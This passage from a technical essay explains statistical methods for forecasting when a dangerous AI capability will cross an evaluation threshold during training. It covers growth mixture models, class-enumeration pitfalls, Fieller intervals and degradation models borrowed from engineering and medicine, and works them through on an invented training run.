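Each *f* is an ordinary latent growth curve model for one class, with its own average level and slope, and each *π* is the share of cases in that class. The shares add up to 1. Classes can also differ in their variances or the shape of their curves.

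If the cases are skills, one class might rise early and level off, another rise steadily, and a third stay flat and then jump. If the cases are runs, one class might train stably and another fail, as two of the PolyPythias runs did. The best published candidate for real classes is probably the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which some copies of a model never learned an answer format that the others learned.

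Nobody observes which class a case belongs to, so the model estimates the probability that it belongs to each one. Software usually does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Suppose four skills have measured slopes of 0.35, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.85 in log-odds per doubling of tokens. The developer first guesses that half of all skills belong to a slow class with an average slope of 0.40, and half to a fast class with an average of 0.70. Within each class, measured slopes have a variance of 0.0306, of which 0.01 is real variation and 0.0206 is error from testing only three checkpoints.

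The expectation step calculates the probability that case *i* belongs to class *g*:

*rᵢ_g* = *π_g f_g*(*yᵢ*) / (*π₁f₁*(*yᵢ*) + … + *π_G f_G*(*yᵢ*))

| Measured slope | Probability of slow class | Probability of fast class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.45 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 95% |

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractional memberships and re-estimates the classes. The fast class's new share is the average of its column, 56%. Its new average slope is the average of the four slopes weighted by that column, 0.73. The same calculation with the slow class's column gives 0.43. A full fit also updates the variances. The software repeats both steps, starting from the new values, until the fit stops improving. The result can be a local optimum, so analysts repeat the process from many random starting guesses.

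The invented hazardous skill has a slope of 0.55, midway between the two starting averages, so it is equally likely to belong to either class. As before, it would cross at about 12.9 trillion tokens if it belongs to the faster class and at about 22 trillion if it belongs to the slower one. A mixture model would therefore give the two forecasts equal weight, and their average, near 17 trillion, would not describe either class.

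### The group-based version

The criminologist Daniel Nagin developed a simpler version, group-based trajectory modelling, in which all cases in a class have the same underlying curve and any differences between them are noise. The model has fewer parameters and is easier to fit to a small sample, but it needs more classes to describe the same data.

Suppose that slopes vary continuously around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A group-based model could match their average and spread with three classes: 17% of skills at 0.53, 67% at 0.70 and 17% at 0.87. An analyst might call these slow, typical and fast learners, although no gap separates them. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) discuss reading such classes as an approximation to a continuous distribution, like the bars of a histogram. They note that researchers often still want to treat the classes as literal subpopulations. *Identifying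 typical trajectories in longitudinal data*, a comparison of three such methods, also advises describing the classes as a representation of individual variation, not just as underlying types.

### Choosing the number of classes

Expectation-maximisation needs to know the number of classes in advance. Analysts therefore fit models with one class, two classes and so on, and compare them. The most common measure is the Bayesian information criterion:

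BIC = −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of cases. Lower values are better. With 50 cases, ln *n* is 3.9, so each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2 to be worth including.

Analysts use the bootstrap likelihood-ratio test to check whether a second class improves the fit more than chance would. The analyst fits a one-class and a two-class model and records the improvement, then simulates many data sets from the fitted one-class model and fits both models to each. If only 2% of the simulated data sets show as large an improvement as the real one, the analyst concludes that one class is not enough.

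Entropy measures how clearly the model sorts the cases:

entropy = 1 − Σ(−*rᵢ_g* ln *rᵢ_g*) / (*n* ln *G*)

The sum covers every case and class. Entropy is 1 if every case belongs to one class with certainty and 0 if every case is equally likely to belong to any class. For the four skills above it is 0.45, which is poor. Many analysts prefer solutions with high entropy, but it can't show whether the classes are real, because a model can split a single skewed population into a large cluster and a long tail and still assign cases with near certainty. Entropy is also undefined for a one-class model, so it can't help with the most important comparison, between one class and several.

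### One population that looks like several

In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that BIC and similar measures can favour several classes when only one population exists. They simulated people who all followed the same linear growth model, but whose scores were not normally distributed. Models with more than one class fit better, even though the estimates within each class were largely meaningless. They fit better because a sum of normal distributions can imitate a skewed one, with a large class covering the bulk of the scores and a small class covering the tail.

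*Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020) repeated this design with five measurements per person and four sample sizes. It used 500 generated data sets for each condition and 100 random starts for each fit. Every two-class result below is a false positive.

| Cases | BIC, normal scores | BIC, slight skew | BIC, moderate skew | Bootstrap, normal | Bootstrap, slight skew | Bootstrap, moderate skew |
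|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 68% | 32% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% | 3% | 14% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% | 3% | 94% | 100% |

(The 68% may be an error, since the average difference in BIC between the two models was about the same in all three conditions with 50 cases.)

More cases make BIC more reliable when scores are normal, but eventually make both methods worse when scores are skewed. In a large sample, the poor fit of a single normal distribution becomes detectable, and the only correction the analyst has allowed is a second class. The moderate skew, 1.6, is common in social science data. AIC, a similar measure with a lighter penalty, wrongly favoured two classes in at least 72% of the data sets in every condition.

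One remedy is to let the scores within each class be skewed and heavy-tailed. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues did this with the skew *t* distribution, BIC never favoured the false second class. However, all their simulated data sets had only one class, so the simulation doesn't show whether the skew *t* would miss real classes.

They also fitted four versions of the model to the reading scores of 3,856 American schoolchildren. The best BIC came from four classes with the skew *t*, five with normal distributions, and six with each of the other two. The number of classes therefore depended on the choice of distribution, a technical assumption that few readers of such a study would notice.

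### Floors, ceilings and wrong curves in benchmark scores

Benchmark scores can easily be more skewed than this. Suppose that, at one checkpoint, the log-odds of 1,000 skills are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical skill then scores 5%, a skill two standard deviations above the mean scores 50%, and a skill two below scores 0.2%. The percentages have a skewness of about 2.5, and fitting a mixture model to them would probably produce a large class of undeveloped skills and a small class of developed ones. A ceiling produces the reverse pattern, with most skills near 100% and a tail of lower scores.

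A floor can also create classes that appear to differ in growth. Suppose two skills both gain 0.55 in log-odds per doubling of tokens, one starting at −2 and the other at −8. After four doublings, the first has gone from 12% to 55%, and the second from 0.03% to 0.3%. On a 200-task test, the second skill's most likely score at each checkpoint would be zero. The percentages would seem to show a growing class and a flat class, though the skills differ only in where they start.

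The binomial growth model removes much, but not all, of this problem, because scores of zero carry little information about growth. On multiple-choice tests, a growth model that ignores guessing will treat a score stuck at 25% as a real plateau in skill.

Assuming the wrong curve has a similar effect. If log-odds rise steadily against log tokens but the analyst fits straight lines against tokens, the fastest-growing skills will bend away from their lines the most. Adding a class with a different slope or variance will absorb part of that bend and improve the fit. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* warns that errors in specifying the model can bias the curves and lead to too many classes. Analysts can check for this by counting classes with a model that assumes no particular curve and seeing whether the growth model gives the same number. *Using Latent Profile Models and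 Unstructured Growth Mixture Models* (Liu, 2011) compared two such models with a linear growth mixture model in a simulation where the assumed shape of growth was wrong.

### The replies to Bauer and Curran

Several statisticians published replies alongside the 2003 paper. Bengt Muthén, who had helped to invent the method, proposed further statistical tests and argued that analysts should also judge classes by what they predict outside the data. For example, they could check whether a class of pupils with poor growth in mathematics went on to drop out of high school. Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly argued that the worry about wrong models was misplaced, because no statistical model is true and a false one can still summarise data and make good predictions.

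Neither reply disputed the central result that one skewed population can yield several classes. In their response, Bauer and Curran accepted that a mixture model might still be useful for description and prediction. They maintained that the available checks could not always distinguish real classes from a single skewed population, and that a model that gets this wrong is less useful for explanation.

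This is a fairly favourable outcome for a developer, who can test a forecast of the crossing time without settling whether the classes exist. If a two-class model predicts the later scores of finished runs better than a one-class model does, it is worth using. The comparison should include a one-class model with skew or heavy tails, since otherwise the two-class model may do better only because its second class describes the tail. The developer should not claim that a skill "belongs to the safe class", because that is an explanation rather than a prediction, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

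### Tens of cases are too few

Guerra-Peña and colleagues used at least 50 cases, far more than the 20 skills or ten runs that a developer might have. With so few skills or runs, the bootstrap test's low false-positive rate is little evidence that it works well, because a test that rarely detects anything also produces few false positives.

The number of cases needed depends mostly on how far apart the classes are. Consider two equal classes with average slopes of 0.40 and 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10 within each. A second class adds two parameters, its average and its share. On average, BIC will favour it when

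*nK* > ln *n*

where *K* is how much the second class improves the log-likelihood per case. If the developer knew every slope exactly, the classes would be three standard deviations apart, *K* would be about 0.063, and about 70 skills would be enough. With slopes from three noisy checkpoints, the error widens each class until the averages are only 1.7 standard deviations apart. *K* then falls to about 0.004, and the developer needs over 1,700 skills. Differences in starting level could lower this number, but more checkpoints would help much more reliably.

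Treating each of the 200 tasks as a case gives a larger sample, but a single task provides much less information than a whole test unless the developer runs it many times at each checkpoint.

Rare classes are harder still. If one skill in ten jumps late, a sample of 20 skills will contain two late jumps on average, and has a 12% chance of containing none. Two cases are too few to usefully estimate when such jumps happen or how much their timing varies. Estimation can also fail if every class has its own variance, because the software can fit a class to a single case and shrink its variance towards zero, which raises the likelihood without limit. Giving all classes the same variance, or using a prior, prevents this.

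Successful examples have far more data. In *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories*, Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues (2026) combined a mixture of growth models with a neural network that compresses many medical measurements into a few. They simulated 500 patients, each with about 20 visits, in three classes that differed in the timing of a rise, the timing of a temporary peak and the rate of a decline. On held-out patients, the method's classes agreed with the true ones at 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.76 when the missing visits depended on a patient's earlier results. But the researchers supplied the number of classes, which a developer would not know.

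### Why a flat start is uninformative

The class that matters most for safety is the one that stays flat and then jumps. Suppose that some hazardous skills never develop in a run, while others jump late. Until the jump, both classes have the same curve, so *f* has the same value for both and cancels out of the expectation step:

P(late jump, given flat scores so far) = *π*(jump) / (*π*(jump) + *π*(never))

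The answer depends only on how common the two classes are. Better tests and more checkpoints from the flat period would not change it, as long as the skill is flat and not growing at a level too low for the test to detect.

The current run adds only the fact that the skill has not jumped yet. Suppose 30% of initially flat skills in finished runs eventually jump, and a third of those have done so by 4 trillion tokens. If the current skill is still flat at that point, the probability that it will jump falls from 30% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.70), or about 22%. The reduction is modest, and both the 30% and the one-third come from other runs.

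To do better, the developer needs information that differs between the classes before the jump. The model can let a case's class probability depend on its known properties:

ln(*π*(jump)/*π*(never)) = *δ₀* + *δ₁z*

Here *z* could be the number of steps in a task, the model's size, or the model's success rate on single steps. Estimating *δ₁* requires finished runs with many skills that jumped and many that didn't. For the most dangerous skills, there may be no examples of either in a comparable model.

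### Hidden states and clusters in real training runs

Researchers have already sorted records of real training runs into groups, but not scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Most have used a hidden Markov model. A growth mixture model assigns each whole run to one class, whereas a hidden Markov model assigns each checkpoint to a state and estimates the probability of moving between states, so each run is represented as a sequence of states.

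Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fitted such models to 14 statistics of a network's weights, such as their average size and spread. They trained most of their networks from 40 seeds and used BIC to choose the number of states. One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. On this task, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Some runs went directly from the first state to the state with low error. Others went through one or two additional states and needed thousands more passes over the data to reach it.

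The team called these additional states detours because some runs skip them, and runs that spend more time in them tend to learn the task later. The share of time that a run spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in when it learned the task. On ordinary image classification, where all runs followed the same path, the same measure explained only 9%, which was not statistically significant.

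The 98% is less impressive than it looks. Hu and colleagues calculated the shares from whole runs, and a run that learns late will naturally spend more time in the states that come before learning. They say plainly that they were not forecasting from earlier checkpoints. More promisingly for a forecaster, the paths divided early in training. In an image classifier that the team had deliberately made unstable, 29 of 40 runs made one early transition and learned after about 3,500 steps on average. The 12 that made the other took about 7,300 steps, but with a wide spread. (One run made both.)

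The classes also depended on the training set-up. When the team made a standard change to the first task's network to stabilise training and used smaller batches, the network learned about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared. A developer who found two classes of run in a small experiment therefore could not assume that a large run with different settings would fall into the same classes, or into distinct classes at all.

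Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method to the PolyPythias, using five states for every model size. Almost all runs passed through the states in the same order, and at most sizes at similar times. The ten runs with 160 million weights, for example, entered the third state after 18,000 steps, give or take 800. The two failed runs diverged from the others well before their benchmark scores fell, which is the closest thing in this research to an early warning. But the team saw this only afterwards, with a model fitted to complete runs, and it could not predict final scores from partial runs until late in training.

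Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, asked whether changing the order of the training text creates new phases. They trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. They then fitted one hidden Markov model to the runs of the 14-million-weight model under all four orderings. Five states gave the best BIC and AIC. The runs went through the same sequence of states under every ordering and differed mainly in how long they spent in each. The study made no forecasts, but its result suggests that the differences between ordinary runs are often in timing, which a growth model with a single class and varying slopes or break points can describe.

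A hidden Markov model's states, like classes, may not reflect real divisions. The model has to divide training into discrete states even if the network's weights grow smoothly, just as a group-based model divides a continuous distribution into groups. In the stable image classifiers, two measures of the weights' size rose at every transition, as they would under smooth growth, so a sequence of five states is not evidence of five distinct stages of learning.

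Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples instead of runs or checkpoints. They used density clustering, which forms groups where many curves lie close together and leaves isolated curves unassigned, so the analyst doesn't set the number of groups. They clustered each direction of movement in the weights separately, so one example could belong to several groups. For a task that depends on several skills, this is more suitable than a mixture model with one class per case.

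To date a breakthrough in a curve *f*, they find the time *t* at which this quantity is largest:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

It compares the change just after *t* with the change just before, so it measures how sharply the curve bends. The calculation needs a later checkpoint, at *t* + Δ, and nobody can know which bend is the largest until the run ends. A developer could calculate the same quantity during a run and treat any bend above a fixed size as a warning, but the warning would come at least Δ after the skill had begun to improve rapidly.

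## Forecasting when a capability will cross its threshold

A fitted curve gives one expected score for each point in training. The developer instead needs the probability that the hazardous skill reaches 50% by 8 trillion tokens, when the next test is due, and the probability that it does so by 12 trillion, when the run ends. Reliability engineers have a similar problem with parts that wear out. A tyre fails when its tread falls below a safe depth, and engineers have to estimate when that will happen from measurements of tyres that are still safe. Lu and Meeker (1993), in *Using Degradation Measures to Estimate a Time-to-Failure Distribution*, fitted a growth model to such measurements and used simulation to get a distribution of failure times from it. Most of their method also works for a training run.

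### Simulating the rest of the run

Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models*, define a part's failure time as the first moment at which its wear reaches the threshold, which matches the crossing time *T* of a training run. The developer can estimate the distribution of *T* in four steps:

1. Draw a level and a slope from the posterior, which is the distribution of values that remain plausible after the tests. The two must come from the same draw, because they are correlated.
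2. Extend that line to the end of the run, adding random disturbances along the way.
3. Record the first point at which the path reaches the threshold, or record "no crossing" if the run ends first.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of paths that cross by 8 trillion tokens estimates the first probability, and the share that cross by 12 trillion estimates the second.

The forecast must count the paths that never cross the threshold. If 70% of paths never cross and the developer averages the crossing times of the rest, the result will look like a confident forecast of an early crossing. If the developer is sure that no crossing has happened yet, the simulation should drop any path that crosses before the latest test. Dropping such paths changes nothing in the invented run, because a score of 25% is far below the threshold.

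### The invented run's crossing time

For a straight line without disturbances, a formula can replace the simulation. Take the line through log-odds against log tokens, and let *u* be the number of doublings since the middle checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens. The fitted line is

height = −1.651 + 0.5493*u*

and the 50% threshold is at a height of 0. The line gets there after 1.651/0.5493 ≈ 3.01 doublings, which is 16 trillion tokens.

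The scores' standard errors, calculated earlier from the 200 tasks, make both numbers in the formula uncertain. The variance of the line's height is

variance = 0.01327 − 0.00963*u* + 0.02056*u*²

The last term is the slope's variance multiplied by *u*², so the uncertainty grows quickly beyond the data.

| Tokens | Height of the line | Standard error | Height ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 trillion | −0.55 | 0.28 | −2.00 |
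| 12 trillion | −0.23 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 16 trillion | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.01 |
| 32 trillion | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 64 trillion | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| 128 trillion | 1.64 | 0.83 | 1.97 |

If the developer had no opinion about the line before seeing the scores, the two probabilities follow directly from the last column. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 2.00 standard errors about 2% of the time and by at least 0.65 about 26% of the time, so the chance of a crossing is about 2% by 8 trillion tokens and 26% by 12 trillion.

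The same column also gives a 95% interval for the date. The interval contains every date at which the line's height is within 1.96 standard errors of the threshold. At 8 trillion tokens the line is just too low, and at 128 trillion it is just too high. To find the exact ends, set the squared height equal to 1.96² times the variance:

(−1.651 + 0.5493*u*)² = 3.84 × (0.01327 − 0.00963*u* + 0.02056*u*²)

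Collecting terms gives 0.2228*u*² − 1.7772*u* + 2.6760 = 0, with solutions *u* = 2.01 and *u* = 5.96. The interval therefore runs from 2 trillion × 2^2.01 to 2 trillion × 2^5.96, or about 8 to 125 trillion tokens. Giving the more precise scores more weight would narrow it to 8 to 112 trillion. The run is planned to end at 12 trillion, well inside either interval, so we can't tell from these scores whether the capability will cross its threshold before then.

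This is Fieller's method, which Edgar Fieller published in 1940. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a date estimated in this way is one uncertain number divided by another, the slope. That makes the interval lopsided. Starting from the line's height at 4 trillion tokens, a line whose slope is one standard error above the estimate reaches the threshold at 12 trillion, 4 trillion earlier than the best estimate, and one whose slope is one standard error below reaches it at 26 trillion, 10 trillion later. Part of the difference comes from the logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the last.

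A common shortcut, the delta method, gives a symmetric interval for the crossing date of 16 trillion tokens plus or minus 16 trillion, so the skill might have crossed its threshold before training began. Franz finds the method very accurate when the ratio's denominator is many standard errors from zero. Here the denominator is the slope, which is only 3.8 standard errors from zero.

If the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's interval has no upper end, because a flat line, which never crosses the threshold, fits the scores acceptably. With about 50 tasks instead of 200 and roughly the same scores, the interval would include every date after 5.6 trillion tokens. With even weaker data, it can include every possible value. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) discusses an economic study whose 95% interval covered every possible value, from zero to infinity,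 and calls this "an embarrassing conceptual problem", since such an interval is certain to contain the true value.

A better formula can't remove the problem. Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. Reporting only the finite intervals doesn't help either, because those intervals may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. The missing upper end matters little to this developer, because the run stops at 12 trillion tokens and even an upper end of 125 trillion would be far beyond that.

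### Disturbances and noisy tests

The calculation so far assumes that the skill follows a straight line exactly and that only the measurements are noisy. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships* (2026) separates three kinds of randomness in engineering data: differences between units in starting level and rate, disturbances that accumulate over time, and measurement error. For a training run, the growth factors cover the differences in starting level and rate, and the test's sampling error covers the measurement error. The accumulating disturbances would include a stretch of unusually useful training text, which might raise the skill permanently.

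Engineers usually model accumulating disturbances as a Wiener process, in which each interval adds an independent random amount with a variance proportional to the interval's length. If these disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds per doubling, the chance that the invented skill is above the threshold rises from 2% to 5% at 8 trillion tokens, and from 26% to 30% at 12 trillion. Three checkpoints are too few to estimate this standard deviation, so the estimate has to come from longer runs.

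With disturbances, the skill can also cross the threshold and fall back. *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (2026), a study of faults in electric motors, therefore distinguishes the probability of being past a threshold at a given time from the probability of having reached it by then. If the invented run's line were known exactly and only the disturbances were random, the skill would be above 50% at 12 trillion tokens in 18% of runs, but would have reached 50% by then in 21%. The second probability is the relevant one for safety, because a checkpoint from when the skill was above the threshold may have been saved by the developer or stolen.

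Better data on the curve would not remove this kind of uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* predicts the benchmark scores of finished models, and its prediction intervals are wide mainly because scores scatter around the curve, and less because the curve itself is uncertain.

The developer also has to decide whether to forecast when the skill itself crosses the threshold or when the test score does. Engineers have defined equipment failure in both ways. According to *Residual lifetime prediction for heterogeneous degradation data by Bayesian semi-parametric method* (2025), Lu and Meeker count a unit as failed when its true degradation crosses the threshold, while others count it as failed when its measured degradation does.

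If a developer tests often, a test score can reach the threshold well before the model's underlying skill does. With a threshold of 50%, a checkpoint that would solve 46% of tasks on average has about a 14% chance of reaching it on a test of 200 tasks. If the skill stays at 46% for five tests with independent errors, the chance that at least one score reaches 50% is about 54%. A developer that tests more often will therefore tend to record an earlier crossing, even when the skill is the same. Requiring two high scores in a row reduces these false crossings but delays detection of the real one.

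To forecast when a score will cross the threshold, the simulation adds test noise to each path and checks it only on the planned test dates. With one test at 8 trillion tokens, the noise raises the chance of recording a crossing from 2% to about 4%. The company's planners need this probability if its policy takes effect when a score reaches 50%. The chance that the model has the dangerous skill still depends on the underlying path.

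### What more tasks and more checkpoints buy

When every score has the same error variance and the errors are independent, the slope's variance is

variance of slope = error variance / Σ(*x* − mean *x*)²

where *x* is the position of each checkpoint on the time axis. Three checkpoints one doubling apart have positions 0, 1 and 2, and the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Adding checkpoints halfway between them raises the sum to 2.5. The slope's standard error falls by a factor of √(2/2.5), or about 11%. If the developer keeps three checkpoints but spreads them over twice the range, the sum is 8 and the standard error halves.

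The easiest way to double the range would be to start earlier, at a quarter of a trillion tokens. This would reduce the slope's standard error by roughly 30% rather than by half, because the score there is only 3.6% on the fitted line, and a score that close to zero has a large error in log-odds. Extending the range forward to 16 trillion tokens isn't possible in a run that stops at 12 trillion.

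The next table compares some realistic options. It assumes that any new scores fall on the existing line.

| Data | Standard error of the slope | 95% interval for the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 checkpoints, 200 tasks each | 0.143 | 8 to 125 trillion |
| 2 more checkpoints between 1 and 4 trillion | 0.127 | 8.5 to 84 trillion |
| 1 more checkpoint at 6 trillion | 0.102 | 10 to 42 trillion |
| 3 checkpoints, 800 tasks each | 0.072 | 11 to 32 trillion |

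One test at 6 trillion tokens improves the forecast more than two tests between the existing ones, because it extends the range of the data and shortens the extrapolation. However, the developer has to wait for it and loses 2 trillion tokens of lead time.

The 800-task test gives the narrowest interval, and the developer doesn't have to wait for more training because the new tasks can be run on saved checkpoints. It reduces from 26% to about 10% the estimated chance that the capability will cross its threshold by 12 trillion tokens. But the interval still includes 12 trillion, and the calculation covers only the error from sampling tasks and answers. If performance on the whole test also fluctuates by 0.10 in log-odds from one checkpoint to the next, as in the earlier example, the interval widens to 9 to 51 trillion tokens.

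The formula also requires independent errors. If errors persist from one checkpoint to the next, neighbouring scores partly repeat the same information, so extra checkpoints add less. If errors half a doubling apart have a correlation of 0.6, going from three checkpoints to five reduces the slope's standard error by less than 1%, even with the best weighting. *Accelerated Degradation Tests* (Meeker, Escobar and Lu, 1999) recommends simulating data with the same correlation and refitting the model to see how much the answer varies.

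Records of real runs also show that forecasts improve when more of the run has been observed. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods could forecast the loss or reward of 682 public training runs from the first 20% of each run. A score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect. On a subset of the runs, they also varied how much the forecaster saw. Their best curve fitter, a neural network trained on synthetic learning curves, scored −1.13 after 5% of the run, 0.18 after 10% and 0.48 after 20%. Extrapolating from only 5% of the run was therefore much worse than assuming no further change.

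They also gave two large language models the same part of each run in ten times finer detail. The forecasts hardly improved.

### Several curves at once

Every interval so far assumes that log-odds rise steadily with log tokens. As the section on the time axis showed, three other straight lines fit the scores about as well and cross at very different times. The forecast should include this uncertainty, and one way is to weight the curves by how well they fit. The usual measure is AIC, which has the same *k* and *L* as BIC but a fixed penalty of 2 for each parameter:

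AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Each curve gets a weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2), and the weights add up to 1. The four lines all have two parameters, so their relative weights depend only on how well they fit.

| Straight line through | Weight | Crosses by 8 trillion | Crosses by 12 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against tokens | 22% | 76% | 98% |
| Percentage against tokens | 26% | 26% | 88% |
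| Log-odds against log tokens | 27% | 2% | 26% |
| Percentage against log tokens | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| Weighted average | | 24% | 51% |

The chance of a crossing before the next test is now 24%, compared with 2% using the single line, and the chance of a crossing before the run ends is 51%, compared with 26%.

The weights are almost equal because only the middle score distinguishes the lines, and their differences there are well within the noise. Even with 800 tasks per test, the weights would range only from 14% to 35%.

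The 51% therefore mostly reflects an assumption that the four shapes were equally plausible to begin with. Adding a fifth shape or leaving one out would change the answer without any new evidence. The developer should choose the shapes before seeing the scores and show the separate rows along with the average.

Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of average, using three curve shapes weighted by AIC. Its typical error was 20% smaller than that of repeating the last value on one group of 96 RL runs, but 26% larger on another group of 54. So averaging over shapes protects against picking one bad curve, but it doesn't help much when all the curves are wrong in the same direction.

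A close fit to early scores is also poor evidence about later ones. Patel, Reddy and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, they fitted S-shaped curves to the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks against the logarithm of training steps. They then predicted its accuracy at step 1.4 million, about four doublings later. The predictions were off by 5.5 percentage points on average and 12.9 at worst. On one common-sense benchmark, the curve fitted the early checkpoints closely, but the prediction was still off by 10.5 points.

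In the invented run, the line fitted to log-odds against log tokens predicts 44% at 12 trillion tokens, 6 points below the threshold. An error as large as the average Patel and colleagues found would nearly close that gap. The comparison is rough, because this forecast reaches only 1.6 doublings ahead but is based on far fewer checkpoints than their curves were.

Patel and colleagues cut the average error to 2.4 points by forecasting from how well each checkpoint predicts the words of a written solution, instead of from the number of training steps. A model can start to assign high probability to the right solution steps well before it can solve the task alone. Applying this method to a hazardous skill would require experts to write out solutions to hazardous tasks, and the study tested the forecasts only on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

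The best evidence about the shape of a learning curve comes from finished runs. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) learns directly from past curves what shape is typical and how much curves vary around it. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of power laws and the synthetic-curve network, most clearly when only a small part of the new curve was visible. They kept improving as the number of past curves grew.

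The similarity of past runs matters as well as their number. When Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the complete loss curves of the three most similar past runs, its error fell by 39%. Three random runs reduced the error by about 3%, which may have been chance. When the similar runs had to come from a library of only 17, the error fell by 10%, probably because few of them were similar enough.

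### A planned change of stage

None of the four lines allows for a change in training stage, such as the start of RL after 12 trillion tokens of pretraining. More checkpoints or more tasks wouldn't help, because they would only measure pretraining more precisely.

In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 versions of a model with 124 million weights. In half of them, a code change froze part of the network, but only after the first 20% of training. Across 36 pairs of runs that differed in this change, the run ahead at the 20% mark finished ahead 46% of the time, which is about chance. Two language models that were also given a description of the planned change picked the winner in all 36 pairs. One of them predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

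So a later change can be predicted, but only from knowledge of what such changes do. Less is known about what they do in RL. The best curve fitter in the study scored 0.62 on the loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning but only 0.13 on RL rewards, where the best language model scored 0.43.

In the simulation, the developer can model the start of RL as a break and draw the gain from the distribution of gains in earlier runs. At the end of pretraining, the invented skill has expected log-odds of −0.23, with a standard error of 0.35. Suppose RL raised the log-odds by an average of 1.0 in comparable finished runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs. The expected level after RL is then 0.77, with a standard deviation of √(0.35² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.70, and the chance that the skill ends above the threshold is about 87%. If the average gain was 0.3 instead, the chance is 54%, compared with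 26% without RL.

The size of the RL gain therefore matters more than anything the developer can learn from the three checkpoints. If no comparable run exists, the developer should use a wide distribution for the gain and plan new tests early in the RL stage. The developer can also end the forecast at the end of pretraining, as long as they clearly state that limit.

Engineers and doctors treat such breaks in a similar way. *Boundary crossing probabilities for diffusions with piecewise linear drifts* (2012) models a system whose rate of wear changes from one stage to the next, and estimates the later rate from when units crossed a higher level of wear. *Individualized dynamic prediction of survival with the presence of intermediate events* (Papageorgiou, Mokhles and colleagues, 2019) models patients who have a second operation during follow-up, which can change both the path of their measurements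 and their risk of the final event. Both sets of estimates depend on other units or patients that have already been through the change.

### What carries over from engineering

The engineering method is most useful because it doesn't require any failures. An engineer can estimate when parts will fail while every part in the test is still working, and a developer can forecast a crossing that no model has yet made. *A comparison of degradation and failure-time analysis methods* (Lu, Meeker and Escobar, 1996) found that measuring wear also gives more precise estimates than using failure times alone, except in extreme cases. In the same way, a small model's run that never reaches 50% still helps estimate slopes, as long as its scores are above zero.

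But engineers usually have many similar units, and often know why they wear out. Meeker and colleagues analysed simulated tests of 34 electronic components at three high temperatures. The simulation used a model based on limited real tests. A known chemical reaction determined the shape of the degradation curve, and a standard law of chemistry linked temperature to the reaction rate. From about six months of test data, they estimated that 14% of components would fail within 15 years at normal temperature, with a 90% interval from 0.5% to 64%.

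The interval is that wide because few components were tested at the temperature closest to normal use and because the extrapolation is long. Smaller models are a little like heated components in that they give quick results under different conditions, but no equally well-established law connects the growth of hacking skill in a small model to its growth in a large one. A developer with one frontier run and an assumed curve should expect a wider interval than the engineers' and be suspicious of a narrower one.

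Clark and colleagues also compare path models, which treat deviations from a smooth curve as errors, with process models, which treat them as real changes that accumulate. They recommend path models in most cases because these are flexible and easy to combine with physical knowledge, but warn that path models can make the forecast look too certain when the deviations are large. That warning applies strongly to a training run, where the developer has little physical knowledge and the skill fluctuates.

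### Joint models from medicine

The invented example defines the dangerous event as a score of 50%, but real danger may begin at a lower or higher score. Engineers make a similar distinction between a lamp that counts as failed by convention once it dims to 60% of its original brightness and a bulb that burns out. Meeker and colleagues suggest treating the level at which the second kind of failure occurs as random. If the developer thinks the dangerous level is most likely 50% but gives it a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds (roughly 40% to 60% for one standard deviation either side), the chance of passing it by 8 trillion tokens rises from 2% to 13%, and the chance by 12 trillion rises from 26% to 33%.

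Doctors often face this kind of event. A blood test may show a disease progressing, but no particular reading causes death. Joint models combine a growth model for the repeated measurements with a model for the time of the event. In a common form, the risk of the event at time *t*, for someone who has not yet had it, is

risk(*t*) = *h₀*(*t*) × exp(*αm*(*t*))

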